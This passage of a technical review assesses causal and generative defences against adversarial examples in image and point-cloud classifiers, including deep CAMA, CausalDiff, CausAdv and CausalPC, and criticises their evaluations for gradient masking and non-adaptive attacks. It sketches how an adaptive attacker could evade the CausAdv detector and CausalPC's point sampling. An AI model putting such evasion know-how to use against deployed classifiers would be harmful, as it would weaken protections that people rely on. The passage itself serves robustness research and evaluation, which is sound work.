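Hua and colleagues cite earlier work which found that variational bottlenecks suffer from gradient obfuscation, so EOT was an obvious test here too, but they don't report one. The attack they call adaptive is a standard C&W attack with 20 steps. They do check that black-box attacks are weaker than white-box ones, and their defence barely passes, with 36.02% accuracy under black-box PGD and 35.89% under white-box PGD. That gap is much smaller than the 1.51-point uncertainty reported for the black-box figure. Knowing the network's weights apparently didn't help the attacker, which is a classic symptom of gradient masking. The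 bottleneck without the causal term fails the check under the single-step attack, with 39.40% accuracy for black-box and 41.89% for white-box.

Hua and colleagues' table also contains what seems to be the only published re-measurement of CiiV. Under l-infinity AutoAttack, CiiV's accuracy was 33.14% on a ResNet-34 and 34.20% on a WideResNet, nine to ten points below the 43.23% that Tang and colleagues report for their own network. Part of the gap may come from training. Hua and colleagues' ResNet-34 had a clean accuracy of 91.53%, well above Tang and colleagues' 86.89%, which might mean that they used milder noise or a weaker consistency loss. They were also promoting a competing method, and AutoAttack is not tailored to CiiV, so this is not an independent adaptive test. Nobody seems to have published one for CiiV, or any outside test of the causal bottleneck.

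## Generative models of the causes of an image

Every defence discussed so far ends in a network that maps an image directly to a label. Deep CAMA and CausalDiff instead model how a label and other hidden causes produce an image, and they classify a new image by working out which causes would best account for it. Neither needs adversarial examples for training, but both run a long, random procedure for every prediction. This makes them hard to attack properly, so it is easy to overestimate their robustness.

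### How deep CAMA models a digit

In deep CAMA's graph, a picture x has a label y, fixed causes z such as writing style, and manipulable causes m such as a shift. Zhang and colleagues treat these causes as independent, so the model's joint probability is a product:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x | y, z, m)

A neural network supplies the last factor by turning y, z and m into separate sets of features and merging them into a picture. Two more networks estimate the hidden variables, m from the picture alone and z from the picture, the label and m. The result is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a common type of generative model, with its hidden variables split into two groups.

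Computing the exact probability of a picture would mean adding up every possible writing style, so training raises a lower bound on it instead. When all the training pictures are clean, Zhang and colleagues set m to 0 and raise the bound on

log p( x, y | do(m = 0) )

The do-notation makes no difference here because no arrow leads into m, so setting m to 0 is the same as observing that it is 0. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhang and colleagues' paper, but the meta-reviewer wrote that the causal aspect looked "somewhat decorative", because removing every causal notion would leave the model unchanged.

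To classify a picture, deep CAMA draws a value of m from its estimate, draws several values of z for each possible label, and estimates how probable the picture is under that label. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into probabilities for the labels. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the log-probability of a picture is −100 under "7", −102 under "1" and far lower under every other label. The gap of 2 gives "7" a probability of 88%. If the digit is then shifted but m is still set to 0, the log-probabilities might fall to −180 under "7" and −179 under "1", which makes "1" the more probable label. If m represents the shift correctly, they might be −104 and −109, and "7" is much more probable.

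But a model that trained with m fixed at 0 has never learned what a shift does. Zhang and colleagues therefore tune it at test time, on the unlabelled test pictures. Since the labels are unknown, tuning raises a bound on the probability of the picture summed over all of them:

log Σ exp( bound on log p(x, y) )

The tuning loss also includes some of the original training data. Tuning updates only the networks that depend on the manipulation, m. The networks for the digit, y, and the writing style, z, stay fixed because a manipulation doesn't change how either one affects the image. If those networks could change, tuning on shifted digits might overwrite what the model had learned about the shape of a 7.

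### Shifted and attacked digits

Zhang and colleagues compared deep CAMA with an ordinary fully connected network on MNIST digits shifted vertically or horizontally. Deep CAMA did only slightly better without tuning, but clearly better after tuning on half of the shifted test digits. Tuning on 1% of them was enough for it to learn a vertical shift. Tuning deep CAMA on one kind of shift did not harm its accuracy on the other, whereas ordinary networks got worse at horizontal shifts when their training data included vertical ones.

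The baselines in these tests were weak. One reviewer suspected that an ordinary network trained on both kinds of shift would handle both, and another asked Zhang and colleagues to compare deep CAMA with other models with hidden variables. They added a conditional VAE and a variational bottleneck, which performed nearly as well as deep CAMA on vertical shifts but much worse under PGD. The second reviewer also suggested giving these models the same test-time tuning, which would have separated the benefit of tuning from that of the model.

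Suppose a camera records its exposure setting c along with a measurement x, and both the label y and the exposure affect x. A generative classifier compares labels by p(x | y, c), so a dark picture with a low recorded exposure doesn't mislead it. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with five classes and recorded causes. These data weren't pictures, and the causal argument's prediction is clearest in that setting. When the recorded causes were shifted, an ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically, while deep CAMA's barely changed. The result depends on the classifier having c as an input and on p(x | y, c) staying the same, and an attacker who edits pixels directly leaves no such record of the change.

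Deep CAMA also did much better than the ordinary network on digits attacked with FGSM and PGD. Tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy. These are large gains for a model trained only on clean digits, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks, which depend on the victim model.

Zhang and colleagues also generated the adversarial examples before tuning the model. They measured accuracy on these examples, tuned the model on the whole attacked test set and then measured accuracy on it again. The perturbations were designed for the model's original weights, and almost any change of weights might have made them less effective. An adaptive attacker would target the tuned model instead. Tuning on a whole test set of attacked pictures also favours the defender, since a deployed classifier might meet one attacked picture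 among thousands of clean ones.

The PGD results may have another problem. PGD can stall when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, and generative classifiers easily become that certain because they add up evidence over all the pixels. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 in log-probability is enough to cause this. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that is an average difference of only 0.02 per pixel. The tests of Deep CAMA used standard attacks from a software library, and Croce and Hein's remedy for this failure appeared only in the same year as Deep CAMA.

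Natural pictures were harder for deep CAMA. VAE-based classifiers get fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, so Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA only on telling aeroplanes from frogs. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 88.85%, against 95.60% for a convolutional network. It was again more robust than the convolutional network, but tuning added only 5 to 8 points. PGD with a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, defeated the tuning as well.

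The meta-reviewer suggested to Zhang and colleagues that the model might seem robust simply because its clean accuracy was so low, and pointed out that an adversary would not need to attack it on CIFAR-10. The comparison with adversarial training supports this complaint. The leading network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, far more than a VAE-based classifier gets right when it is not under attack.

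### CausalDiff's two groups of factors

CausalDiff replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, a much stronger generator of natural pictures. To train one, a program adds random noise ε to a picture x, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and a network learns to predict the noise from the result. Its average error,

E(x) = average of ‖ predicted noise − ε ‖²

also measures how natural a picture looks. Up to a small constant, −E(x) is a lower bound on the log-probability of x, so changing a picture to reduce the error makes it more probable according to the model.

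CausalDiff (Zhang et al.) gives its diffusion network two additional inputs: the label-causing factors S and the remaining factors Z. An encoder, which is a large image network, estimates both from the image. Inside the diffusion network, Z multiplies the features and S is added to them. This is meant to let S change what the features mean while limiting Z to changing their style. But Z can also change their meaning if it multiplies different features by different amounts, so the design alone doesn't keep content out of Z.

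The training loss has to do the rest. It has four terms:

1 · (noise-prediction error, given S and Z)
+ 0.01 · (cross-entropy of the label predicted from S)
+ 0.00001 · (dependence between S and Z)
+ 0.01 · (KL divergence of S and Z from a standard normal distribution)

The noise-prediction term makes S and Z together describe the picture, and the cross-entropy makes S predict the label. A helper network measures the dependence between S and Z by predicting S from Z, and the penalty is how much better it predicts with the picture's own Z than with another picture's. The KL term limits how much detail S and Z can store.

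Zhang and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In their causal graph,

I(S, Z; X, Y) = I(S; Y) + I(S, Z; X) − I(S; Z) − I(X; Y)

The last term depends only on the data, so training can't change it. If the graph is right, S and Z are independent and I(S; Z) is zero. The encoder's estimates of S and Z may still be dependent, so the penalty pushes them towards independence. Larger weights on the penalty made the diffusion model collapse.

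Training uses only the noise-prediction term for the first 1,440 passes through the data, then the full loss for another 560. The program hides S and Z in a tenth of cases, so the same network also learns to predict noise without them.

Pictures generated from S alone suggest that training worked roughly as intended. When the input shows only a brown horse's head, the picture generated from S shows a generic horse, while Z keeps details such as the colour. The pictures don't rule out that S also stores shortcuts, such as the water behind a ship.

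### From an attacked picture to a label

At test time, CausalDiff works in three steps:

1. Purification. Five steps of gradient descent change the picture to reduce the diffusion model's error, with S and Z hidden. Each step uses one random draw of noise, at a level chosen at random from the 50 lightest.
2. Inference of the factors. The encoder makes a first estimate of S and Z from the purified picture. Ten more gradient steps adjust this estimate so that the diffusion model, given S and Z, predicts noise on the picture better. Each step averages over ten noise levels.
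3. Classification. A classifier predicts the label from S and ignores Z.

The purification method comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Its defence, RDC, is CausalDiff's closest rival but uses no causal factors. After purification, RDC runs the diffusion model with each possible label in turn, such as "ship" or "truck", and picks the one that gives the smallest noise-prediction error. Chen and colleagues show that an ideal version would choose the class whose known pictures are closest to the input, as measured by a weighted average of squared distances. This explains RDC's robustness by distances between pictures rather than by causes.

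On an A6000 graphics card, CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds to make a prediction, about 450 times as long as a large ordinary network (0.011 seconds).

### The reported results

Zhang and colleagues report these percentages for CIFAR-10. StAdv is an attack that shifts pixels slightly in space instead of changing their colours.

| Test | CausalDiff | RDC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.23 | 89.85 |
| AutoAttack, l-infinity, 8/255 | 83.01 | 75.67 |
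| AutoAttack, l2, 0.5 | 86.33 | 82.03 |
| StAdv | 89.84 | 89.45 |
| BPDA with 20 EOT draws, l-infinity, 8/255 | 88.48 | 75.67 |

CausalDiff's l-infinity AutoAttack result is 9.3 points above the leading entry on RobustBench, although it would not qualify for that leaderboard because it is random and runs an optimisation loop before answering. Adversarial training tends to protect mainly against the kind of attack used in training. CausalDiff isn't trained on any attack, so its high scores on all four tests are the main argument in its favour.

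CausalDiff does less well on CIFAR-100. It classifies 56.25% of images correctly under l-infinity AutoAttack, against 53.12% for RDC, but its accuracy on clean images is 65.62%, against RDC's 80.47%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy to too few training samples and a weaker diffusion model than RDC's.

The third dataset, GTSRB, consists of pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. CausalDiff's accuracy is 97.85% on clean pictures, 80.86% under both l-infinity and l2 AutoAttack, and 86.13% in artificial fog. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reaches 74.78% under l-infinity AutoAttack, 80.47% under l2 AutoAttack, and 78.13% in fog.

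### How many pictures the percentages come from

Zhang and colleagues give a sample size only for the GTSRB tests, which used 512 randomly chosen images. CausalDiff's five CIFAR-10 percentages fit the same sample size. They match 462, 425, 442, 460 and 453 correct answers out of 512, each to two decimal places.

With n pictures and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is √( p(1 − p)/n ). For CausalDiff's 83.01% on 512 pictures, it is 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 86%. CausalDiff's lead over RobustBench's best network is much larger than this sampling error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its 7.3-point lead over RDC's 75.67% is also unlikely to be luck if RDC was tested on a similar sample, since it is nearly three standard errors of the difference. But differences of a point or two mean little. For example, StAdv lowered CausalDiff's score by only two pictures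 out of 512, and CausalDiff's lead over the best adversarially trained network on GTSRB under the l2 attack was also two pictures.

The CIFAR-100 sample was probably smaller. All eight percentages for the diffusion-based defences in that comparison correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 128, which would be very unlikely if the sample were 512. With 128 pictures, the standard error of CausalDiff's robust accuracy is 4.4 points, and its lead over RDC is only four pictures, which is too small to show that CausalDiff is more robust.

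CausalDiff's answers also vary from run to run because of the random noise. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also tested diffusion defences on 512 pictures, but repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, which was often between one and two points. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, citing the amount of computation the attacks require. None of these calculations covers the larger risk that the attacks missed some adversarial examples.

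### Gradients through the iterative steps

Without purification or the ten adjusting steps, CausalDiff's encoder and classifier have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. All the measured robustness therefore depends on these iterative steps, and the attack has to work through them.

Zhang and colleagues sent gradients through the whole pipeline, which is better than the practice in many earlier evaluations. *NADD* (2026), a paper on a newer diffusion defence, criticises one group of designers for leaving the diffusion model out of the gradient, and describes another common shortcut, the adjoint method, as inexact. Shortcuts are less necessary for CausalDiff because it takes only fifteen gradient steps per prediction.

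Even exact gradients can be a poor guide, however. Leaving out momentum, a purification step is

x ← x − 0.1 · ∇E(x)

so an attacker who differentiates through it needs the second derivative of E. In a direction where this second derivative is 5, each step multiplies the attacker's gradient by 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, and five steps multiply it by about 0.03. In a direction where it is 30, each step multiplies the gradient by −2, and five steps by −32. Gradients can thus vanish in one direction and explode in another on the same picture, which can cause gradient masking.

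A small multiplier can also mean that purification does remove perturbations in that direction. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a picture. An attacker with a budget of eight brightness levels can make larger changes, which may have quite different effects.

The noise adds another difficulty, because every prediction uses five random draws for purification and a hundred for inferring the factors. Croce and Hein recommend averaging over draws when attacking random defences, but Zhang and colleagues list AutoAttack's four standard components and mention no averaging. Its absence may weaken Auto-PGD more than plain PGD, because Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising and returns to the best point so far. When the loss is noisy, that point may seem best only because of a favourable draw.

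### Why the tailored attack did less damage

AutoAttack reduced CausalDiff's accuracy to 83.01%, while BPDA with EOT reduced it only to 88.48%, even though one would expect BPDA with EOT to be the more dangerous attack on a randomised purification defence. Of the 462 images that CausalDiff normally classifies correctly, AutoAttack made it misclassify 37 and BPDA with EOT made it misclassify 9.

BPDA's substitute is probably the cause. Purification is meant to undo perturbations, so its derivative differs most from the identity function's in the directions that matter to an attacker. The substitute gradient therefore steers the attacker towards changes that the purifier removes. The ten steps that infer S and Z don't output an image, so the identity function cannot replace them, and Zhang and colleagues don't say what they used instead.

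The two attacks have complementary weaknesses:

| Attack | Gradients through the iterative steps | Averaging over draws | CausalDiff's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Full | None reported | 83.01% |
| BPDA with EOT | Substitute | 20 draws | 88.48% |
| PGD with EOT | Full | 20 draws | Not reported |

CausalDiff was not tested against PGD with EOT and nearly full gradients, the attack that Lee and Kim had recommended for evaluating diffusion defences more than a year before CausalDiff appeared. They tried this attack, BPDA and AutoAttack on DiffPure, a purification defence. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, had also relied on AutoAttack, StAdv and BPDA with EOT. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. BPDA was also weaker than AutoAttack against CausalDiff, so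 the lack of a PGD result is worrying.

PGD with EOT has since become common in this field. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, uses 200 steps, 20 draws per step and exact gradients, and keeps AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training. It explains that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences because these defences obfuscate their gradients.

CausalDiff might hold up better than DiffPure did. DiffPure adds a lot of noise to a picture and then removes it, whereas CausalDiff uses light noise and changes the picture only slightly. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of RDC vary exceptionally little between draws. They also ran AutoAttack with both exact gradients and BPDA gradients. If CausalDiff's gradients are as stable as RDC's, averaging over 20 draws would help the attacker little. Zhang and colleagues could easily have checked the stability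 of CausalDiff's gradients by computing them several times on the same picture, but they don't report doing so.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over a purifier's random draws may not be enough, because different draws can require conflicting changes to the picture and the average then works well for none of them. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. They also object to judging each adversarial example by a single prediction, because an attacker may be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. If a picture fools the classifier on one draw in ten, a single prediction will usually count it as robust, but an attacker with ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that there is no agreed way to treat randomness in these tests, so researchers should at least state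 which rule they used.

The compute required is a real obstacle to such tests. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that a reliable attack on the original DiffPure takes 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion network per picture. For CausalDiff, an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step would take about 420,000, since each prediction takes 105 evaluations. But the AutoAttack run already required a lot of compute. A picture that survives the first three components goes through 5,000 predictions in Square Attack alone, compared with 4,000 gradient computations for PGD with EOT. A gradient takes several times as much compute as a prediction, so the missing PGD attack would have needed more than AutoAttack did, but it was probably feasible for 512 pictures, and even 100 would have been informative.

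A test that needs much less compute would examine how the model infers S and Z. With purification switched off, the ten inference steps raise accuracy under AutoAttack from the encoder's 0% to 69.14%, yet their learning rate is only 0.00001. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and a constant gradient, they would move the estimate by about 0.0004 times that gradient. Unless the gradient is very large, the final S is almost the same as the encoder's first estimate, so images that fool the encoder should fool this version too. An evaluator could make adversarial examples against the encoder alone, which is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients, and run each of them once through the ten steps. If most of them still work, the 69.14% is largely an artefact of gradient masking, but if most fail, the steps do correct the encoder's mistakes.

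## Counterfactual methods: detection, correction and training examples

CausalDiff is slow because it infers an image's causes for every prediction. A faster way to use causal reasoning is to change one thing inside the classifier, or in its input, and see how the output changes. If a network labels a picture "ship" because of features that ships usually have, removing those features should lower its confidence. An attacked picture of a truck may get the same label through different features, and that difference might reveal the attack.

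### Removing one filter at a time

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, uses this idea to detect adversarial examples. (CausAdv is unrelated to CausalAdv, the training method.) The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many filters, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. CausAdv removes one filter at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

CIᵢ = p(predicted class) − p(predicted class with filter i removed)

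Debbi calls a filter causal if its counterfactual information (CI) is positive. CausAdv then compares the picture's CI values with those of a prototype, the picture of the predicted class that the network classifies most confidently.

Suppose a network has only four filters and labels two new pictures "ship". The CI values might be:

| Picture | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Correlation with prototype |
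|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype ship | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Ordinary ship | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Attacked truck | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, CausAdv flags a picture if the correlation is below 0.5, so it would flag the truck. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it flags a picture if the predicted class is not among the five whose prototypes correlate best with the picture. Debbi tried three other rules, which flagged pictures with no positive CI values, unusually few zeros, or different top filters from the prototype's.

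"Causal" has a narrower meaning here than in the causal diagnosis of adversarial examples. A filter that responds to water is causal in Debbi's sense if removing it lowers the network's predicted probability of "ship", even though the presence of water doesn't make an object a ship. CausAdv therefore tests whether the network is using its usual features, which may include shortcuts.

Debbi tested the correlation rule on 6,000 ImageNet pictures and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and BIM (the basic iterative method, closely related to PGD), plus C&W on ImageNet. CausAdv flagged 66% to 100% of attacked pictures on ImageNet and 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 29.82% of clean ImageNet pictures and 10.14% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

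A false-alarm rate of 30% would make the detector hard to use. If one picture in a hundred is an attack and CausAdv catches 90% of attacks, then out of 10,000 pictures it flags 90 attacked ones and about 2,950 clean ones, so only 3% of its alarms are real. Another rule, which compares a picture's top three filters with the prototype's top ten, flagged all but 29 of 6,000 pictures attacked with untargeted PGD, but it also flagged 4,600 of the 6,000 clean ones.

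### Failed attacks in the detection rate

Debbi's detection rates cover every attacked picture, including those on which the attack failed. On CIFAR-10 most attacks did fail, although the budget was 24 brightness levels, three times the usual one. These are the figures for the untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class:

| Attack | Successful attacks | Attacked pictures not flagged | Reported detection rate |
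|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6,618 | 1,264 | 87.36% |
| PGD | 1,049 | 3,026 | 69.74% |
| BIM | 1,049 | 1,586 | 84.14% |
| Square Attack | 3,552 | 2,071 | 79.29% |

PGD succeeded on 1,049 pictures, and CausAdv failed to flag 3,026 of the pictures PGD had altered. CausAdv could therefore have missed every successful PGD attack and still had a detection rate of 69.74%. The same is true of BIM and of all three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

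The attacks were probably faulty. Single-step FGSM succeeded six times as often as PGD, although one of Athalye and colleagues' checks is that iterative attacks such as PGD should do better than single-step ones. Debbi's explanation for the low success rates, that CIFAR-10 is resilient, is unlikely because the undefended network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a third of this perturbation budget.

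The ImageNet results are more informative. Untargeted PGD succeeded on 5,371 of the 6,000 pictures and CausAdv missed 1,032, so it must have caught at least four fifths of the successful attacks. Debbi also reports that CausAdv far outperforms four other defences, including feature squeezing. But the figures for those defences measure how often they restore an attacked picture's correct label, which is harder than detecting the attack.

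### An attacker who knows about the detector

None of Debbi's attackers knew about the counterfactual test or optimised against it. This matters more than the problems with the detection rates, because an attacker who knows about a detector looks for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. An ordinary attack stops once it finds a perturbation that fools the classifier. If the detector flags the result, we learn only that this perturbation fails the test. Thousands of others within the budget may pass it.

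Against CausAdv, the attacker could add the detector's own statistic to the loss and minimise

L(f(x + δ), t) − λ · ρ( c(x + δ), c_t )

Here t is the class the attacker wants, c(x + δ) is the attacked picture's list of CI values, c_t is the prototype's list, ρ is their correlation, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to passing. In the four-filter example, this attack would try to make the truck activate filters 1 and 2 instead of filter 3.

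The attacker could also use a simpler method called feature matching, because everything CausAdv measures depends on the output of the last convolutional layer. If the attacker makes the truck's output there match that of a real ship, the truck gets both the label "ship" and a normal list of CI values. Nobody seems to have tried either attack on CausAdv, so how often they would succeed within eight brightness levels is unknown. Debbi had reason to expect such attacks, since the CausAdv paper describes a finding by Yu and colleagues that attackers with enough gradient queries can get past detectors.

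CausAdv may be easy to evade even where it performed best. It flagged every BIM example on ImageNet because all their CI values were zero. Debbi takes this to mean that the causal features had disappeared, but the network may have been so certain that removing a filter barely changed its probabilities. Suppose "ship" leads the only other plausible class by 20 in log-probability, and removing a filter cuts the lead to 19. The probability of "ship" then changes by less than one part in a hundred million. If the lead falls from 2 to 1, the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73. The PGD results fit this explanation, since raising PGD's budget from 8 to 16 levels made nearly all of its CI values zero too. An attacker might therefore evade detection by stopping as soon as the label changes, while the lead is still small.

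### Masking parts of the image

In *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) had earlier suggested that causal effects could reveal attacks. They put a small autoencoder inside a trained network to compress its activations into a few nodes, then set one node to zero and measured the average change in the network's output. They repeated this after masking a random 10% of each image, and again after adding adversarial noise.

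Both changes made the measured effect much smaller. For one node in a network that reads chest X-rays, these were the average effects:

| Input | Effect of zeroing the node |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.0138 |
| 10% masked | −0.000012 |
| FGSM | −0.0000056 |
| BIM | 0.000043 |
| PGD | −0.0000040 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the measure could be used to identify adversarial examples. But random masking shrinks the effect about as much as an attack does, so a detector based on the effect's size would also flag pictures with harmless obstructions. On ImageNet, the effects at all three tested nodes were small and positive after masking but small and negative after FGSM, so the sign might help to tell the two apart. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the effects were negative in both cases.

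These are averages over many pictures, but a detector has to judge each picture separately. Yang and colleagues give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. They used standard attacks with a very large budget of 0.3, and tested no attack designed to keep the causal effect normal.

### Recovering the structure of a point cloud

Detection only shows that an answer should not be trusted. In *CausalPC*, a 2024 conference paper, Huang, Zhang and colleagues try to correct the answer. Their inputs are point clouds, which are lists of three-dimensional points like those produced by a self-driving car's laser scanner. An attacker can shift, add or delete points.

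In their causal graph, a physical object O produces the point cloud X. The cloud determines a structure Z, roughly the object's framework, and the structure determines the label Y. An unseen confounder U affects both X and Y. To deal with U, Huang and colleagues use front-door adjustment, a way of estimating an effect despite an unseen confounder when the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable that can be observed. Here the intermediate variable is the structure:

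P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(z | x) · [ Σ P(Y | z, x′) · P(x′ | o) ]

The outer sum runs over possible structures z, and the inner one over the clouds x′ that scans of the same object o might have produced. CausalPC approximates this by sampling:

1. It picks a small set of widely spaced points to represent the structure. Starting from a random point, it repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen.
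2. A neural network fills in extra points to approximate the original object. CausalPC then draws a random subset of them and adds noise, to imitate a new scan.
3. An existing classifier, with some added layers, labels the structure and the new scan together.

The confounder is the weakest part of the argument. Huang and colleagues use one variable, U, "for convenience" to represent sensor noise and the attacker's perturbation, which affect the point cloud, and annotation mistakes, which affect the label. But a scanner's noise doesn't make an annotator choose the wrong label. If the two kinds of noise are independent, they do not confound X and Y, and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X) in this graph.

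The method may still work for other reasons, and the reported gains are large. For DGCNN, a common point-cloud classifier, on the 40 classes of ModelNet40, these are the accuracies under untargeted attack:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | CausalPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM (shifts points) | 0.0% | 22.7% | 75.9% |
| Minimal (shifts points) | 12.6% | 59.0% | 80.7% |
| Gen3D-Pert (shifts points) | 34.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
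| Drop (deletes points) | 69.6% | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| Average | 29.2% | 42.4% | 72.0% |

Under targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, CausalPC cut the attacks' average success rate on DGCNN from 67.8% to 0.7%. The advantage was smaller on PointCNN, another classifier, where CausalPC averaged 66.6% accuracy under untargeted attacks, compared with 64.1% for a filter that only removes outlying points.

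An ablation of CausalPC raises a doubt about the graph. With only the structure as input, accuracy was 31.4% on average and between 28% and 34% under all four attacks. The new scan alone gave 43.2%, and the two together gave 70.1% even without the extra attention layers. If the structure carried everything about the cloud that determines the label, a classifier using it alone should have been much more accurate. Combining two different samples of the same cloud seems to matter more.

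All ten attacks in these tests are older than CausalPC. The main paper doesn't say whether they targeted the classifier with CausalPC's three steps in place or the classifier alone, so the reported figures can't be taken as accuracy under adaptive attack. The difference could be large, since a perturbation that depends on the exact position of each point may stop working after any random resampling. An adaptive attacker would compute gradients through the added points and average them over many random draws.

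The attacker could also target the way CausalPC finds the structure. If five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the procedure starts at 1, it next picks 10, the farthest point. A single stray point is therefore almost certain to become part of the "structure". An existing attack that adds points succeeded at most 2.2% of the time against CausalPC, but it was not designed to exploit this way of picking points.

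### Changing a cause and letting its effects follow

Attackers can also use counterfactuals. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that most attacks change some features without updating anything that depends on them. For example, changing a bank customer's income also changes their debt-to-income ratio. The paper's attack, CADE, changes one variable and recalculates its effects, while keeping everything else about the example fixed.

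They explain which variables to change with a linear model. Suppose x₁ causes the target y, and both y and a separate variable x₃ affect x₂:

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + x₃ + noise

If x₁, x₃ and both noise terms have variance 1, the best linear prediction of y is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. An attacker who raises x₂ by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5, although y does not change. Raising x₃ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, so the two changes cancel and the prediction stays the same. The attacker should therefore change effects of the target, such as x₂, rather than x₃.

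In this model, a predictor that used only x₁, the cause, would be unaffected by either change, but its average squared error on ordinary data would be 1 instead of 0.5.

For images, CADE uses a generative model to estimate the hidden causes, changes some of them, updates their effects and produces a new picture. In one test, the classifier had to sort computer-drawn pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow into 50 classes by the pendulum's angle. Moving the shadow by itself gives a picture that no position of the light could produce. The attacker may change each hidden cause by up to 30% of its range in the pendulum pictures and 70% in photographs of faces. These changes can alter some pixels far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

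Adversarial training offered little protection against CADE. CADE's best version fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 98.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. Random changes to the causes, made without a model to guide them, worked 87.3% of the time. On faces, where the task was to tell whether someone is young, CADE succeeded 47.0% of the time with an ordinary network as a guide and 25.8% of the time with random changes.

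However, much of CADE's success on the pendulum probably comes from flaws in the pictures produced by the generative model. According to Cai and colleagues' theory, moving the light and letting the shadow follow should be harmless, and when they made such pictures with an exact simulator, the attack hardly ever succeeded. When they used the generative model instead, even random movements of the light caused the ordinary ResNet-50 to make errors 57.7% of the time. For the faces, they do not report checking whether people would still give the altered photographs the same label.

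CADE therefore doesn't break defences whose claimed robustness is limited to a pixel budget. It would be a fairer test of deep CAMA, which models manipulable causes. Cai and colleagues cite both deep CAMA and CausalAdv but tested CADE only on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They also didn't test whether retraining networks on CADE's examples would help.

### Training on counterfactual examples

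Other researchers have put counterfactual examples into the training data. Here a "counterfactual" is usually a small change to an input that changes the model's answer, and finding one doesn't require a causal graph. An adversarial example fits the same description. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes the two by purpose, since people make counterfactual examples to understand a model and adversarial examples to harm it.

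For text, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation*, blend the internal representations of two sentences:

blend = λ · (other sentence) + (1 − λ) · (original sentence)

They search for a small λ that still moves the model's prediction away from the original label. Training then weights the original sentence's loss by the model's confidence on the original divided by its confidence on the blend. If those confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, the weight is 1.5.

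The method helps most when data are scarce. On a question-answering task, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 51.8% to 62.7% with a twentieth of the training data, and from 80.8% to 81.8% with all of it. Wang and colleagues also built a training set of 100 examples in which the phrase "on a bench" usually went with the label "contradiction", and a test set of the same size in which it usually didn't. The method raised accuracy on the test set from 35% to 48%, which suggests that the model relied less on the phrase. But they report no attack on the trained model, so none of this is evidence of robustness to an attacker, whether or not the attacker knows the method. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to how they choose the blends.

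Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, return to the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learns from perturbed pictures with wrong labels. When making the perturbations, they add a term that favours changes typical of real pictures in the wrong class. They tested this on WaterBirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The figures below show accuracy on all test pictures and on the worst group, such as waterbirds over land:

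| Training pictures | All test pictures | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 87.56% | 64.97% |
| PGD perturbations, l2 | 86.08% | 56.58% |
| PGD perturbations, l-infinity | 86.02% | 61.72% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.54% | 76.05% |

This gives some support to the causal diagnosis. Networks that learned from PGD perturbations did worst on the group where the background is misleading, which is expected if those perturbations carry information about backgrounds. Plausible counterfactuals seem to carry more information about the birds. However, Sadiku and colleagues did not attack the resulting networks. A network that relies less on the background may still be easy to fool, because the bird's own features can also be fragile.

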